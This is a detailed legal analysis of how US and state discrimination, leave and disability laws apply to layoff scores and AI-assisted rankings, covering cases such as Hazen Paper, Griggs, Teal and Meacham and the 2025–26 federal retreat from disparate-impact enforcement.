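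The inseparability test covers very little of a typical layoff score. Fathers also take parental leave, people without disabilities also catch flu, and a young engineer can earn more than an older clerk. In the example, the total score also led to 47 men losing their jobs, 14 of whom had taken leave. But a measure weakly linked to a status overall can still contain an entry that identifies it. In the US census data that Weerts and colleagues analysed, the column for a person's relationship to the householder had a link with sex of only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet virtually everyone listed as a husband was male. Similarly, most cells in a column of leave reasons are blank, but an entry for childbirth recovery identifies women.

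Combinations of measures can also amount to the protected status. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Attendance identifies someone as a man only when combined with being over a certain age. A three-month gap in logins could appear in anyone's staff records, but if bookings of the lactation room follow it, the worker is almost certainly a mother. Weerts and colleagues expect courts to accept at least some combinations, but how complicated these can be is unsettled.

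### Motive in US law

US courts have mostly looked for a motive. The leading case began when Hazen Paper fired its technical director, Walter Biggins, in 1986. He was 62 and apparently a few weeks short of ten years' service, when his pension would vest and he could no longer lose it. The company said it fired him for doing business with its competitors. A jury found age discrimination, and the appeals court agreed, relying heavily on the evidence about the pension.

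In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that disparate treatment requires that age actually motivated the decision. Age and years of service tend to rise together, but someone under 40 may have spent a whole career at one company while an older colleague has just arrived, so an employer can "take account of one while ignoring the other". Firing a man because his pension is close to vesting also relies on an accurate fact about him rather than a stereotype about older people, though a separate pension statute, ERISA, forbids it.

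The Court left open the possibility that an employer discriminates by age if it targets people close to vesting because it assumes they are older. Whether pension status is a proxy for age therefore depends on why the employer used it. The Court later applied the same reasoning in *Kentucky Retirement Systems v. EEOC* (2008) to a public pension plan in which age itself could make a worker eligible to retire. It found that the plan did not discriminate by age against workers who became disabled after they became eligible to retire on the basis of age.

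In layoffs, *Hazen Paper* matters most when employers select workers by salary. Before it, the appeals courts disagreed about measures that rise with age, and the Seventh Circuit had ruled in 1987 that firing an older worker to save the higher salary that came with seniority was age discrimination. After *Hazen Paper*, an employer that cuts its highest-paid staff to save money is probably not committing disparate treatment, however many of them are over 50. A manager who asks an AI assistant for "people near the end of their careers" and gets a list sorted by salary is in a much worse position, because the request is written evidence of an age-based motive.

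An employer may also know that a measure hurts a protected group without wanting it to. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about job preferences for veterans, who were overwhelmingly men, the Supreme Court required proof that the state had acted at least partly because of the harm to women, not merely in spite of it. Prince and Schwarcz seem willing to go further for software and treat discrimination as intentional when someone keeps using a program they know is discriminating. If an employer saw half its leave-takers on a draft layoff list and approved it anyway, its knowledge might be enough to show intent under their view. Under *Feeney* it would be evidence of intent, but probably not enough alone.

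The Ninth Circuit's *Pac. Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach* (2013) is more favourable to plaintiffs, although it concerns housing. Newport Beach, California, wanted fewer group homes for people recovering from addiction, who count as disabled under federal housing law. Its 2008 ordinance redefined a "single housekeeping unit" as one whose residents share a single written lease and choose their own housemates. Staff choose the residents in nearly all group homes, so existing homes needed special permission to stay and new ones could not open in most residential areas. One council member said publicly that an outright ban would risk an immediate and successful court challenge, and asked people to judge the council by its results. By February 2009 about a third of the homes had closed or were about to.

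The trial court rejected the disparate-treatment claims because the homes had not shown that the city treated comparable people without disabilities better, and it called the evidence of motive irrelevant. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that a jury could find that the city had adopted the ordinance to discriminate. The ordinance was even stricter with boarding houses and fraternities, but that did not defeat the claims because the residential areas had few if any of them. By the same reasoning, an employer that chose a 13-week scoring window to catch people returning from leave could not defend its layoff list by pointing out that it also included a few full-year staff.

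The judges also recognised that if a criterion fits a protected group closely enough, as with grey hair and age, using it amounts to open discrimination and requires no separate proof of motive. This resembles the European idea of an inseparable trait, but the court did not say how close the fit must be. Pregnancy leave would probably qualify, and salary would not. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes that lawmakers develop caps on how strongly a variable may act as a proxy, which would at least give employers a number to check.

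The ruling remains contested. When the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in 2014, Judge O'Scannlain and four colleagues dissented, accusing the panel of inventing "an entirely unprecedented theory" of discrimination. The city then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether such a claim can succeed without proof of discriminatory effects, but the Court declined to take the case (SCOTUSblog, *City of Newport Beach, California v. Pacific Shores Properties, LLC*, 2014). That refusal doesn't endorse the ruling, which binds federal courts only in the Ninth Circuit's western states, including California, where the Meta workers sued.

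### Leave as a "negative factor"

A more direct rule protects workers who take leave under the Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA). They don't need to show that their employer treated any group worse. A Labor Department regulation, 29 CFR 825.220(c), forbids employers to use the taking of FMLA leave as a negative factor in employment actions such as promotions or discipline. It also forbids them to count FMLA leave under no-fault attendance policies, which give a worker a point for every absence, whatever the reason.

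The rule clearly applies when a column for weeks of leave lowers a worker's score. It also covers some sick days, because a day off for a flare-up of a chronic illness can be FMLA leave. A day off for a cold usually isn't, so a simple count of sick days mixes protected and unprotected absences.

The law is less certain when an employer ranks staff by a total that never mentions leave. Holland & Hart warn that the employer may still be penalising leave if the absence lowers the figures that go into the total. Courts disagree about whether the worker must also prove a motive. In *Bachelder v. America West Airlines* (2001), an airline employee was fired over her attendance, and the Ninth Circuit required only that protected leave had been a negative factor in the decision. Several other circuits treat a firing after leave as retaliation and look for evidence that the employer intended to punish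 the worker for taking it. An employer that carelessly ranks staff by an unadjusted total could therefore lose in California and win elsewhere.

Under 29 CFR 825.216, a worker on leave has no greater right to a job than if they had been at work throughout. An employer may lay off someone on leave if it can prove it would have done so anyway. If it closes a whole office, the people on leave from that office lose their jobs with everyone else. But if a worker's original job is safe, the employer can't bring them back from leave into a different job that it already plans to cut.

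If the employer ranked its workers, it has to work out where the worker would have ranked without the leave. In the 1,000-worker example, ranking by yearly total put 48 leave-takers on the layoff list. If all 100 leave-takers had worked the full year at the same pace, the ten slowest would still have lost their jobs, so the employer would have no defence for the other 38. But the regulation refers to a single employee, which suggests changing one person's record at a time and leaving everyone else's as it was. The cutoff then stays at about 76, and only about six of the 48 would have fallen below it, so the employer would have no defence for about 42.

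In *Pagel v. TIN Inc.* (2012), a packaging manufacturer had fired a salesman for poor performance after he took medical leave. The trial court ruled for the company, but the Seventh Circuit reversed that ruling on his FMLA claims. It said an employer need not lower its standards for the time a worker is on the job, but may have to adjust them so that they don't penalise the worker for being away.

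The distinction is easy to apply to the customer support worker who resolved 160 requests in the four weeks after a leave, since that was the normal pace. It is harder to apply if the worker resolved only 100 because colleagues still had the worker's old customers. The worker was on the job in those weeks, so under *Pagel* the employer could apply the usual standard, even though the leave caused the shortfall. The worker would have to argue that the employer violated the FMLA's separate requirement to restore the old job.

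### What disability and pregnancy law add

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, an individual with a disability, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Because the law protects "an individual," one worker can bring a claim without statistics about everyone else. Someone with a hand injury whose low keystroke count put them on the layoff list could do so, even if they took no leave.

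Employers must also make reasonable accommodations, which are changes that let a disabled person do the job, and unpaid leave can be one of them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal job discrimination law, gives an example very close to the yearly total in its 2002 guidance on accommodation. A salesperson takes five months of leave as an accommodation, and the company automatically dismisses anyone whose sales for the year are more than 25% below the median. The EEOC considers it both retaliation and a failure to accommodate to dismiss the salesperson without prorating the sales to account for the leave. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but an employer would struggle to explain why it had ignored it. An employer need not lower a production standard that it applies to everyone, but it has to help the disabled worker meet that standard.

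US law treats pregnancy as sex only because Congress passed a law saying so. In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the Supreme Court found no sex discrimination in a company disability plan that excluded pregnancy, partly because the group that did not become pregnant included women as well as men. This is close to the exact-correspondence argument in reverse, since everyone the exclusion harmed was a woman but not all women were harmed. Congress responded with the Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978, which added pregnancy, childbirth and related medical conditions to Title VII's definition of sex.

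That law also requires employers to treat pregnant workers like others who are similar in their ability or inability to work. An employer that prorates output for someone who was off with a broken leg but not for someone recovering from childbirth has a legal problem, even if it never meant to single out mothers. A food delivery platform made a similar partial correction when it protected riders' rankings after accidents at work but not after some other absences. *Counterfactual fairness* reports that a court considered the difference a deliberate design choice.

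The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, in force since June 2023, requires employers to accommodate limitations related to pregnancy and forbids them to punish workers for using an accommodation. It applies to employers with 15 or more staff, however long the worker has been there. The FMLA generally covers only people who have worked for the employer for at least a year, at a site with 50 or more staff within 75 miles. Someone who took time off to recover from childbirth eight months into a job may therefore have no FMLA claim over a low score but still have one under the newer law.

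### Why leave-takers are not a group under Title VII

In the 1,000-worker example, 48% of leave-takers lost their jobs, compared with 6% of everyone else. That comparison isn't enough for a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin but not having taken leave. A worker would have to compare layoff rates by a listed status. Here that status is sex, which includes pregnancy, and the rates are 13% for women and 8% for men.

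The effect looks much smaller when restated as a difference between women and men. Leave-takers were about eight times as likely as their colleagues to lose their jobs, but women were only about 1.7 times as likely as men, since most women took no leave. If 40 women and 60 men had taken the leave, in proportion to their numbers in the company, the same number of leave-takers, 48, would still have lost their jobs. The termination rate would have been 10% for both sexes, so there would be no disparity to support a sex-discrimination claim, but the FMLA claims would be just as strong.

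This helps explain why the Meta workers sued under several statutes at once. According to Carlton Fields, they rely on the FMLA, Title VII, the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, the ADA and state civil rights laws, and all of them sought or took protected leave or an accommodation in the two years before the layoff. Some took paternity leave. A father among them can argue that the score counted his leave against him, but figures showing that the score disadvantaged women more than men don't help him.

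Another difficulty with restating a disability claim as a comparison between disabled workers and everyone else is that employers often don't know who is disabled. Many people never tell them, and the ADA limits what they may ask. Medical leave records are a poor substitute, since they include people who broke an ankle and leave out people with a lasting condition who never took leave. The ADA's protection for "an individual" is therefore often the more practical route for a disabled worker.

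## How does disparate-impact law judge a layoff formula?

A worker who can't prove a discriminatory motive, and whose claim doesn't fit the leave or disability rules, has to rely on disparate impact. Under Title VII, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have worked as well with less disparity.

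The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law and now argues that agencies have read it too broadly. But Congress hasn't changed the statute, and workers can still sue under it.

### From *Griggs* to the 1991 Act

Duke Power, an electricity company, employed Black workers at one North Carolina plant only in the labour department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, the company began to require new staff in the other departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high-school diploma. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because both requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than White workers and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs.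 Staff who had never met the requirements were doing the work well.

The Supreme Court made disparate-impact claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989). Workers at Alaskan salmon canneries had shown that most canning-line staff were not White and most staff in other jobs were White. The Court held that such figures aren't enough and that workers have to identify the specific practice that causes the disparity. It also required workers to prove that the employer's justification was inadequate.

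In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed the ruling on the burden of proof. The Act wrote the three steps into Title VII and made employers prove their justification, but kept the requirement that workers identify a practice. It also introduced compensatory and punitive damages, but only for intentional discrimination. A worker who wins a disparate-impact claim under Title VII can get the job back, lost pay and legal costs, but nothing for distress. A claim over a layoff score is therefore often worth bringing only on behalf of a large group.

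### Which practice caused the gap?

In the 1,000-worker example, 13% of the women and 8% of the men lost their jobs when the employer ranked workers by yearly output. If the ranking had nothing to do with sex, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one layoff in a hundred. A worker who sues also has to link the gap to a practice, which is easier when the employer used one formula for everyone.

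In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion and no common practice linked them. A company-wide layoff score is a common practice. But if managers each write their own chatbot prompt to get a list of workers to lay off, the employer can argue that each manager followed a separate practice.

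The 1991 Act requires workers to show that each practice they challenge causes a disparity. If the formula is in a spreadsheet, an expert can rerun the ranking with one part removed at a time. Suppose the customer support department's formula puts seven women on a layoff list of ten. If removing the count of resolved requests reduces that to four, while removing the rating or the skills test changes nothing, the count is the part to challenge. A worker who challenges the whole formula may lose, because its parts can be separated.

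The Act makes an exception when the worker shows that the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis". The court may then treat the whole process as one practice. The memorandum that Congress designated as the official guide to this part of the Act gives the example of *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which Alabama set a minimum height and weight for prison guards. Both requirements were meant to measure strength, so a court could consider them together.

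A trained model is a good candidate for the exception. If it has learned to give lower scores to people with long absences, several of its inputs may reveal those absences, so removing any one input barely changes the list. Testing inputs one at a time could therefore suggest that none of them causes the gap, even though together they do. An employer could reply that the expert should remove related inputs in groups, which is often possible with access to the model. The worker has to prove that the inputs can't be separated, and will usually need a court order to get that access from the employer or its vendor.

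A ranking from an AI assistant is even harder to separate into its criteria, since it may not rest on fixed weights. If the employer didn't keep the prompt and the files, nobody can rerun the ranking. Courts have not settled how the exception applies to a language model, but an employer that can't say which criteria determined its list has a weak basis for insisting that the worker name one.

### Why a balanced final list is not a defence

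Managers who review a draft list may try to even it out. Suppose they replace nine women on the example's list with nine men. The final list has 44 women and 56 men, or 11% of the women and 9% of the men, and chance could easily explain the remaining gap.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required candidates for a supervisor's job in its welfare department to pass a written test. About 54% of the Black candidates passed, compared with almost 80% of the White candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the White ones, and argued that the overall result showed no discrimination. The Court held, by five votes to four, that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so promoting other Black workers didn't make up for excluding those who failed the test.

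*Teal* applies most clearly to a cutoff. If an employer lays off everyone who used its AI tools on fewer than half of working days, then picks the remaining names by rating, a balanced layoff total doesn't justify the cutoff. *Teal* applies less clearly to a weighted sum because a strong rating can make up for low AI use, whereas nobody who failed Connecticut's test could be promoted. The 44 women in the example would have to argue that the score effectively decided their layoffs. That argument is stronger if managers approved most of the list without reading it.

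Swapping names by sex also lets the nine men claim disparate treatment. Under *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact before it makes such a change.

### How an employer justifies the formula

An employer that claims business necessity for a layoff has to justify how it chose the people to lay off. A fall in sales may explain why a company cuts 100 jobs, but not why it ranks staff by keystrokes.

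The main federal guide to proving that a selection method is job-related has been the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. They cover decisions about whom to keep as well as whom to hire, and they are the source of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that flags a practice when one group's rate of success is under 80% of the best-placed group's. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes the three kinds of evidence that the guidelines accept:

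- Criterion-related evidence shows that people with higher scores do better at important parts of the job. An employer could score its staff as of the end of one year and check the scores against their work in the next.
- Content evidence shows that the measure is a representative sample of the job. A test that asks support staff to answer real customer requests would qualify.
- Construct evidence shows that the measure captures a trait that matters for the job, such as adaptability. It is usually the hardest kind to produce.

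A ranking by unadjusted yearly output does badly on the first of these. In the example, it understates what leave-takers would produce in a full year by 23 points on average. The employer could say that it wants to reward what each person delivered during the year, but that argument suits a bonus scheme better than a layoff, which decides who will do the remaining work.

Courts disagree about how strong an employer's justification must be. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), Philadelphia's transit police required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which far fewer women than men could do. The Third Circuit held that such a cutoff must measure the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully. Other courts accept a cutoff that correlates significantly with job performance. The stricter rule is hard to apply to layoffs, because an employer often has to choose among people who all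 meet the minimum.

The employer has to show that the ranking itself predicts or measures job performance, and the reasons an AI assistant writes beside each name are not enough to show that.

### When a fairer formula was available

Even a justified formula is unlawful if the employer refused an equally effective one with less disparity. Weekly pace is an obvious candidate for that alternative. In the example, using it instead of the yearly total reduces the number of women laid off from 53 to 40 and keeps faster workers. HR already has the leave dates needed to calculate it.

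The worker also has to show that the employer refused to adopt the alternative, which is hard because staff seldom see a layoff formula in advance. Useful evidence would be an email in which an HR analyst proposed using weekly pace, or a vendor's setting for prorating output that the employer left switched off. It is less clear whether a refusal counts if the employer first makes it in court.

The alternative must also have been available when the employer made its decision. In *Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006), police officers argued that the city should have based some promotions to sergeant on merit instead of an exam. The Seventh Circuit ruled for the city because it had no workable merit process for sergeants at the time. Weekly pace would easily meet that requirement. An adjustment for the slow weeks after a return from leave might not, since the employer would have to work out how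 large it should be.

### Age law and the *Meacham* case

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 or over. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that the Act covers disparate impact, but with an easier defence for employers. They need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, not that the practice was a business necessity. This defence can succeed even if a fairer method was available.

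*Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008) tested that defence on a scored layoff. Knolls, a contractor that worked on nuclear reactors for the US Navy, still had to lay off 31 people after about 100 accepted buyouts. Managers scored their staff on performance, flexibility and critical skills, and Knolls added points for years of service. The totals determined who lost their jobs, and 30 of the 31 people laid off were 40 or over.

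Twenty-eight of them sued. Their expert testified that chance would rarely produce such a result. He also found that the scores for flexibility and critical skills, which left the most to managers' judgement, had the strongest statistical link to the outcome. A jury found for the workers on disparate impact. The Supreme Court later held that the employer has to prove that its factors were reasonable, and acknowledged that this would make such cases harder and costlier to defend.

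The ruling gives workers a substantial advantage when the employer can't explain its score. If the evidence about a vendor's model is inconclusive, the employer loses on that issue. An employer that can explain its score has a good chance of winning, even if the score hurts older staff. A company that cuts its highest-paid people to reduce payroll can cite the saving as its defence, and older workers can't defeat that defence by proposing another way to save as much.

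An EEOC regulation from 2012, 29 CFR 1625.7, lists considerations for judging whether a factor was reasonable. They include how closely the factor relates to the employer's stated purpose, whether the employer defined the factor accurately and trained managers to apply it, how far the employer limited managers' subjective judgement, and whether the employer assessed the effect on older workers and tried to reduce the harm. An "AI readiness" score that each manager fills in by impression would do poorly on this list. Like the flexibility scale at Knolls, it leaves room for stereotypes about older people. The share of working days on which someone used a particular tool would be more objective, but the employer would still have to connect it to the job.

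Age claims are harder to bring in one respect, because workers can't use the 1991 Act's exception for inseparable elements. The Act didn't amend this part of age law, and *Smith* requires workers to identify the specific practice they are challenging. Someone who challenges an opaque score would probably have to present the score itself as the practice.

Older workers have better access to layoff data. An employer that offers severance in a group layoff in return for a waiver of age claims must give workers aged 40 or over the job titles and ages of those it selected, and the ages of those it kept in the same unit. No equivalent rule requires employers to disclose sex or race.

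### Workers over 50 and the *Karlo* ruling

A layoff can hurt people in their fifties without hurting everyone over 40. Suppose a company cuts 20 of 200 jobs.

| Age | Staff | Laid off | Termination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 40 to 49 | 60 | 2 | 3% |
| 50 and over | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| All aged 40 and over | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Workers over and under 40 were laid off at the same rate, but people aged 50 or over were more than twice as likely to be laid off as everyone younger (20% against 7.5%). A score that counts salary could easily produce this pattern.

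In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), the Third Circuit allowed several workers over 50 to claim disparate impact on a subgroup of protected workers, after the trial court had held that they couldn't. The company, which made car windows, had laid off about 100 salaried staff in March 2009 after car sales collapsed. It gave managers broad discretion over whom to lay off and no written guidance.

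The Third Circuit reversed. The law forbids discrimination because of age, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1996 that a 56-year-old could have a claim after being replaced by someone aged 40. The judges also relied on *Teal*, reasoning that favourable treatment of workers in their forties doesn't make up for harm to those in their fifties.

The Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits had rejected such claims. Employers object that workers could try one age line after another until they found a gap. The concern is fair, because an analyst who checks 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 has five chances to find a gap that arose by luck. The Third Circuit treated it as a question about the quality of the evidence, which a judge can assess in each case. As a result, workers could bring this type of claim over a layoff list in Pennsylvania but not over the same list in New York.

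### How the disability rule differs

The ADA's ban on criteria that screen out a disabled individual puts most of the burden of proof on the employer. The employer has to justify the criterion and show that the worker couldn't meet it even with a reasonable accommodation.

A keystroke count is hard to defend as a measure of a software engineer with a hand injury. It is closer to the job of someone who transcribes recordings, but if a transcriber with a hand injury can dictate the same text to a computer, the employer should probably count finished transcripts instead. The ADA applies similar reasoning to employment tests, which must measure the intended skill rather than a worker's impaired manual, sensory or speaking skills, unless the test is meant to measure those skills.

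Employers have less official guidance on this rule than they used to. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review of the agency's work, the EEOC removed a May 2022 document explaining how to keep AI tools from violating the ADA. The ADA is still in force.

### The federal retreat

The federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement began on 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order set a policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible and, according to Seyfarth Shaw, told agencies to give such cases low priority. On 15 September 2025 the EEOC ordered its field offices to close their investigations of disparate-impact charges by the end of that month. It has also cut the jobs of many of the statisticians and labour economists who worked on these cases. Buchanan Ingersoll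 & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025) describes this as scaling back enforcement rather than abandoning it.

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered on 9 June that they were not. It concluded that the 1978 selection guidelines were unconstitutional and contrary to Title VII, partly because they require too much evidence from employers. It counted 34 essential items of documentation in the guidelines for criterion-related evidence, 19 for content evidence and 25 for construct evidence.

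Other agencies acted on that view within months. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed its references to the guidelines effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Labor Department removed its regulations containing the guidelines effective 26 October, according to HR Daily Advisor. The department did so as part of ending race and sex affirmative-action duties for federal contractors.

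The EEOC plans two changes. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that one rule would rescind the guidelines' advice on proving that a method is job-related. The EEOC projected that it would issue this as a final rule in November 2026, without a public comment period, and that the rule would take effect in January 2027. A separate proposal, which must go through public comment, would end the duty to keep records that allow an analysis by race, sex and ethnicity.

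The EEOC had apparently not issued the final rule by early December 2026. By October it had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but there was no report of a published rule. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) covers the commission's votes in the second week of December, none of which concerned the guidelines. The commission voted 2–1 to end the yearly reports in which large employers list their workers by race, ethnicity and sex. Those reports never showed whom an employer had laid off, so losing them hinders the agency's search for suspicious patterns more than it harms a worker who already has a claim.

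### The constitutional argument and the reply

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection bars the government from discriminating by race without an exceptionally strong justification. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact law makes the government responsible for discrimination by private employers. An employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results has a reason to adjust them by race, and the government may not pressure others into doing what it can't do itself. Almost every selection method affects some group more than another, so the pressure is constant. The Office's main example is the *Ricci* case, in which New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had outscored the others. Justice Scalia wrote in that case that the law put "a racial thumb on the scales".

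The opinion also relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting case. The Supreme Court ruled there that section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had amended to cover discriminatory results, imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel want to read Title VII the same way, with three limits:

- An employer would only have to show that its practice was a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Selection methods would be presumed job-related.
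- Workers would have to show from the start of the case that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- An alternative would have to serve the employer just as well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness was reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

The argument against treating disparate impact as only a way to detect hidden intent starts with the statute. The test under the 1991 Act is whether a practice "causes a disparate impact", with no mention of intent. Another part of Title VII already bans intentional discrimination, so a separate disparate-impact provision would add little if detecting intent were its only purpose. Duke Power also lost in 1971 although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that those findings were doubtful, given the plant's history of segregation and when the tests began. That is a reasonable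 point about the facts, but the Supreme Court accepted the findings and ruled that good intent was no defence.

The law also doesn't require equal results. An employer can keep a practice it can justify, and it can correct a bad one without looking at anyone's race or sex. If a company measures weekly pace instead of yearly totals, a father who took leave gains as much as a mother who did. The Office of Legal Counsel contends that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. A company has other reasons to correct for leave, since yearly totals measure pace badly and penalising medical or family leave can violate the FMLA.

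The constitutional objection is also weaker outside race. Courts are less strict with laws that distinguish by sex than by race, and sex is the comparison that matters most for leave-takers. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded age law from its opinion because the Constitution gives no special protection against distinctions by age. It gives none against distinctions by disability either, so the objection offers little support for attacking the ADA's rule.

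For now, the executive branch's position conflicts with existing case law. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims over housing but warned that liability based only on a statistical gap would raise serious constitutional questions. The Court hasn't applied *Callais*, a voting decision, to employment. *Callais* makes it more likely that the Court will narrow Title VII too, but *Griggs* and the 1991 Act bind the lower courts until it does.

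A layoff formula that penalises leave could be vulnerable even on the Justice Department's reading. The employer would easily show that counting output was reasonable, but the Office of Legal Counsel also reasons that refusing an alternative with no downside suggests the employer wanted the disparity. An employer that knew it could measure weekly pace but kept using the yearly total would fit that description fairly well. The opinion isn't entirely consistent, since elsewhere it limits liability to irrational or arbitrary practices, and a judge who followed that passage might never consider the alternative.

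### What workers and states can still do

The June opinion doesn't bind courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says employers can still face liability under Title VII and predicts that defendants will start using the department's arguments in court. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, Christopher Patrick, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis, points out that courts still cite the selection guidelines as the standard approach.

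Rescinding the guidelines wouldn't end that use immediately. The National Law Review expects the change to remove employers' safe harbour but not their liability, since both the worker's claim and the employer's defence come from the statute. It is unclear whether judges will keep treating the guidelines as persuasive. An employer that throws away its evidence of how it tested a layoff score, assuming nobody will ask for it, may later need it to defend itself.

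A worker still has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, even if the agency won't pursue it. The deadline is 180 days after the layoff, or 300 days in states with their own enforcement agency. Once the EEOC closes the charge and issues a notice, the worker has 90 days to sue. The Supreme Court held in *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010) that each use of a discriminatory selection method can start a new deadline. Workers can therefore challenge a layoff score built three years ago each time the employer uses it to cut jobs.

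Men can bring disparate-impact claims as well as women, and White workers as well as Black workers. The Office of Legal Counsel emphasizes this, citing the language of *Griggs*. It could matter if employers rely on language models, since Wang and colleagues found that models in hiring tests chose women more often than otherwise identical men. If a model similarly favored women in a layoff, the men selected would have a claim.

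Workers have lost free help from an agency with investigators, statisticians and the power to demand an employer's data. A private plaintiff has to find a lawyer and an expert willing to wait for payment until the case is won. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, has objected to the retreat, arguing that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain biases, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports. Losing the agency's help also matters more when employers use such tools, because analysing a vendor's model takes more expertise than checking a seniority list.

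States can fill part of the gap because their agencies enforce their own discrimination laws, which neither the executive order nor the June opinion changes. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act covers disparate impact and applies to employers with at least five employees, compared with 15 under Title VII. Some states have added rules on automated decisions. An employer that uses one layoff score across the country therefore has to meet the standards of the strictest state where it has employees, whatever the EEOC does with its guidelines.

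## What do the newer rules on automated decisions require in a layoff?

Discrimination law applies to a layoff list whether a manager or a program drew it up. Newer rules apply to the software itself. Some cover hiring but not layoffs, and others do not apply if a person really makes the decision.

| Rule | Does it cover layoffs? | What the employer must do | Who can enforce it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
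| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Yes, if the decision is automated or relies heavily on a score | Have a person decide, or rely on an exception | Workers and data protection authorities | May 2018 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No | For hiring and promotion, audit for bias and give notice | The city | July 2023 |
| California civil rights regulations | Yes | Avoid discriminatory tools and criteria, and keep records for four years | Workers and the state | October 2025 |
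| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | Yes | Avoid discriminatory effects and tell staff about AI use | Workers and the state | January 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Yes, if no person is genuinely involved | Give notice, assess risks, and offer an opt-out or an appeal | The state | January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Probably | Give notice before and after, offer review, and keep records for three years | The attorney general | January 2027 |
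| EU AI Act | Yes | Oversee the system, keep logs and tell staff | National regulators | December 2027 |

### California's two sets of rules

Of the newer rules, California's civil rights regulations apply most directly to a layoff score. They implement the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act and have applied since 1 October 2025, according to *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025). Workers can complain to the state's Civil Rights Department or ask it for a notice that lets them sue.

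The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) covers any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or "facilitates human decision making" about one. Freedom from discharge counts as a benefit, so the rules cover a layoff score even if a manager approves the decision. The definition excludes spreadsheet software that doesn't itself make the decision, which may exempt the customer support department's formula. That exemption would help the employer little, because the ban on discrimination also covers "selection criteria."

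The regulations define a proxy as "a characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act". The definition doesn't depend on the employer's reason for using the measure, and it gives no figure for how close the correlation must be. Pregnancy leave would clearly qualify. Leave in general probably isn't a proxy for sex. In the 1,000-worker example, the correlation between being a woman and having taken leave is only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. A long medical leave is more likely to be a proxy for disability, which California defines more broadly than federal law does.

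Under California's regulations, using a proxy is unlawful only if the proxy discriminates and no defence applies. Selecting workers by yearly output can also be unlawful, even if output isn't a proxy, because the regulations, like Title VII, make an employer justify any neutral measure that has an adverse impact. For adverse impact, the regulations adopt the 1978 federal selection guidelines by name. If the EEOC rescinds its own version, that won't by itself remove them from California's rules.

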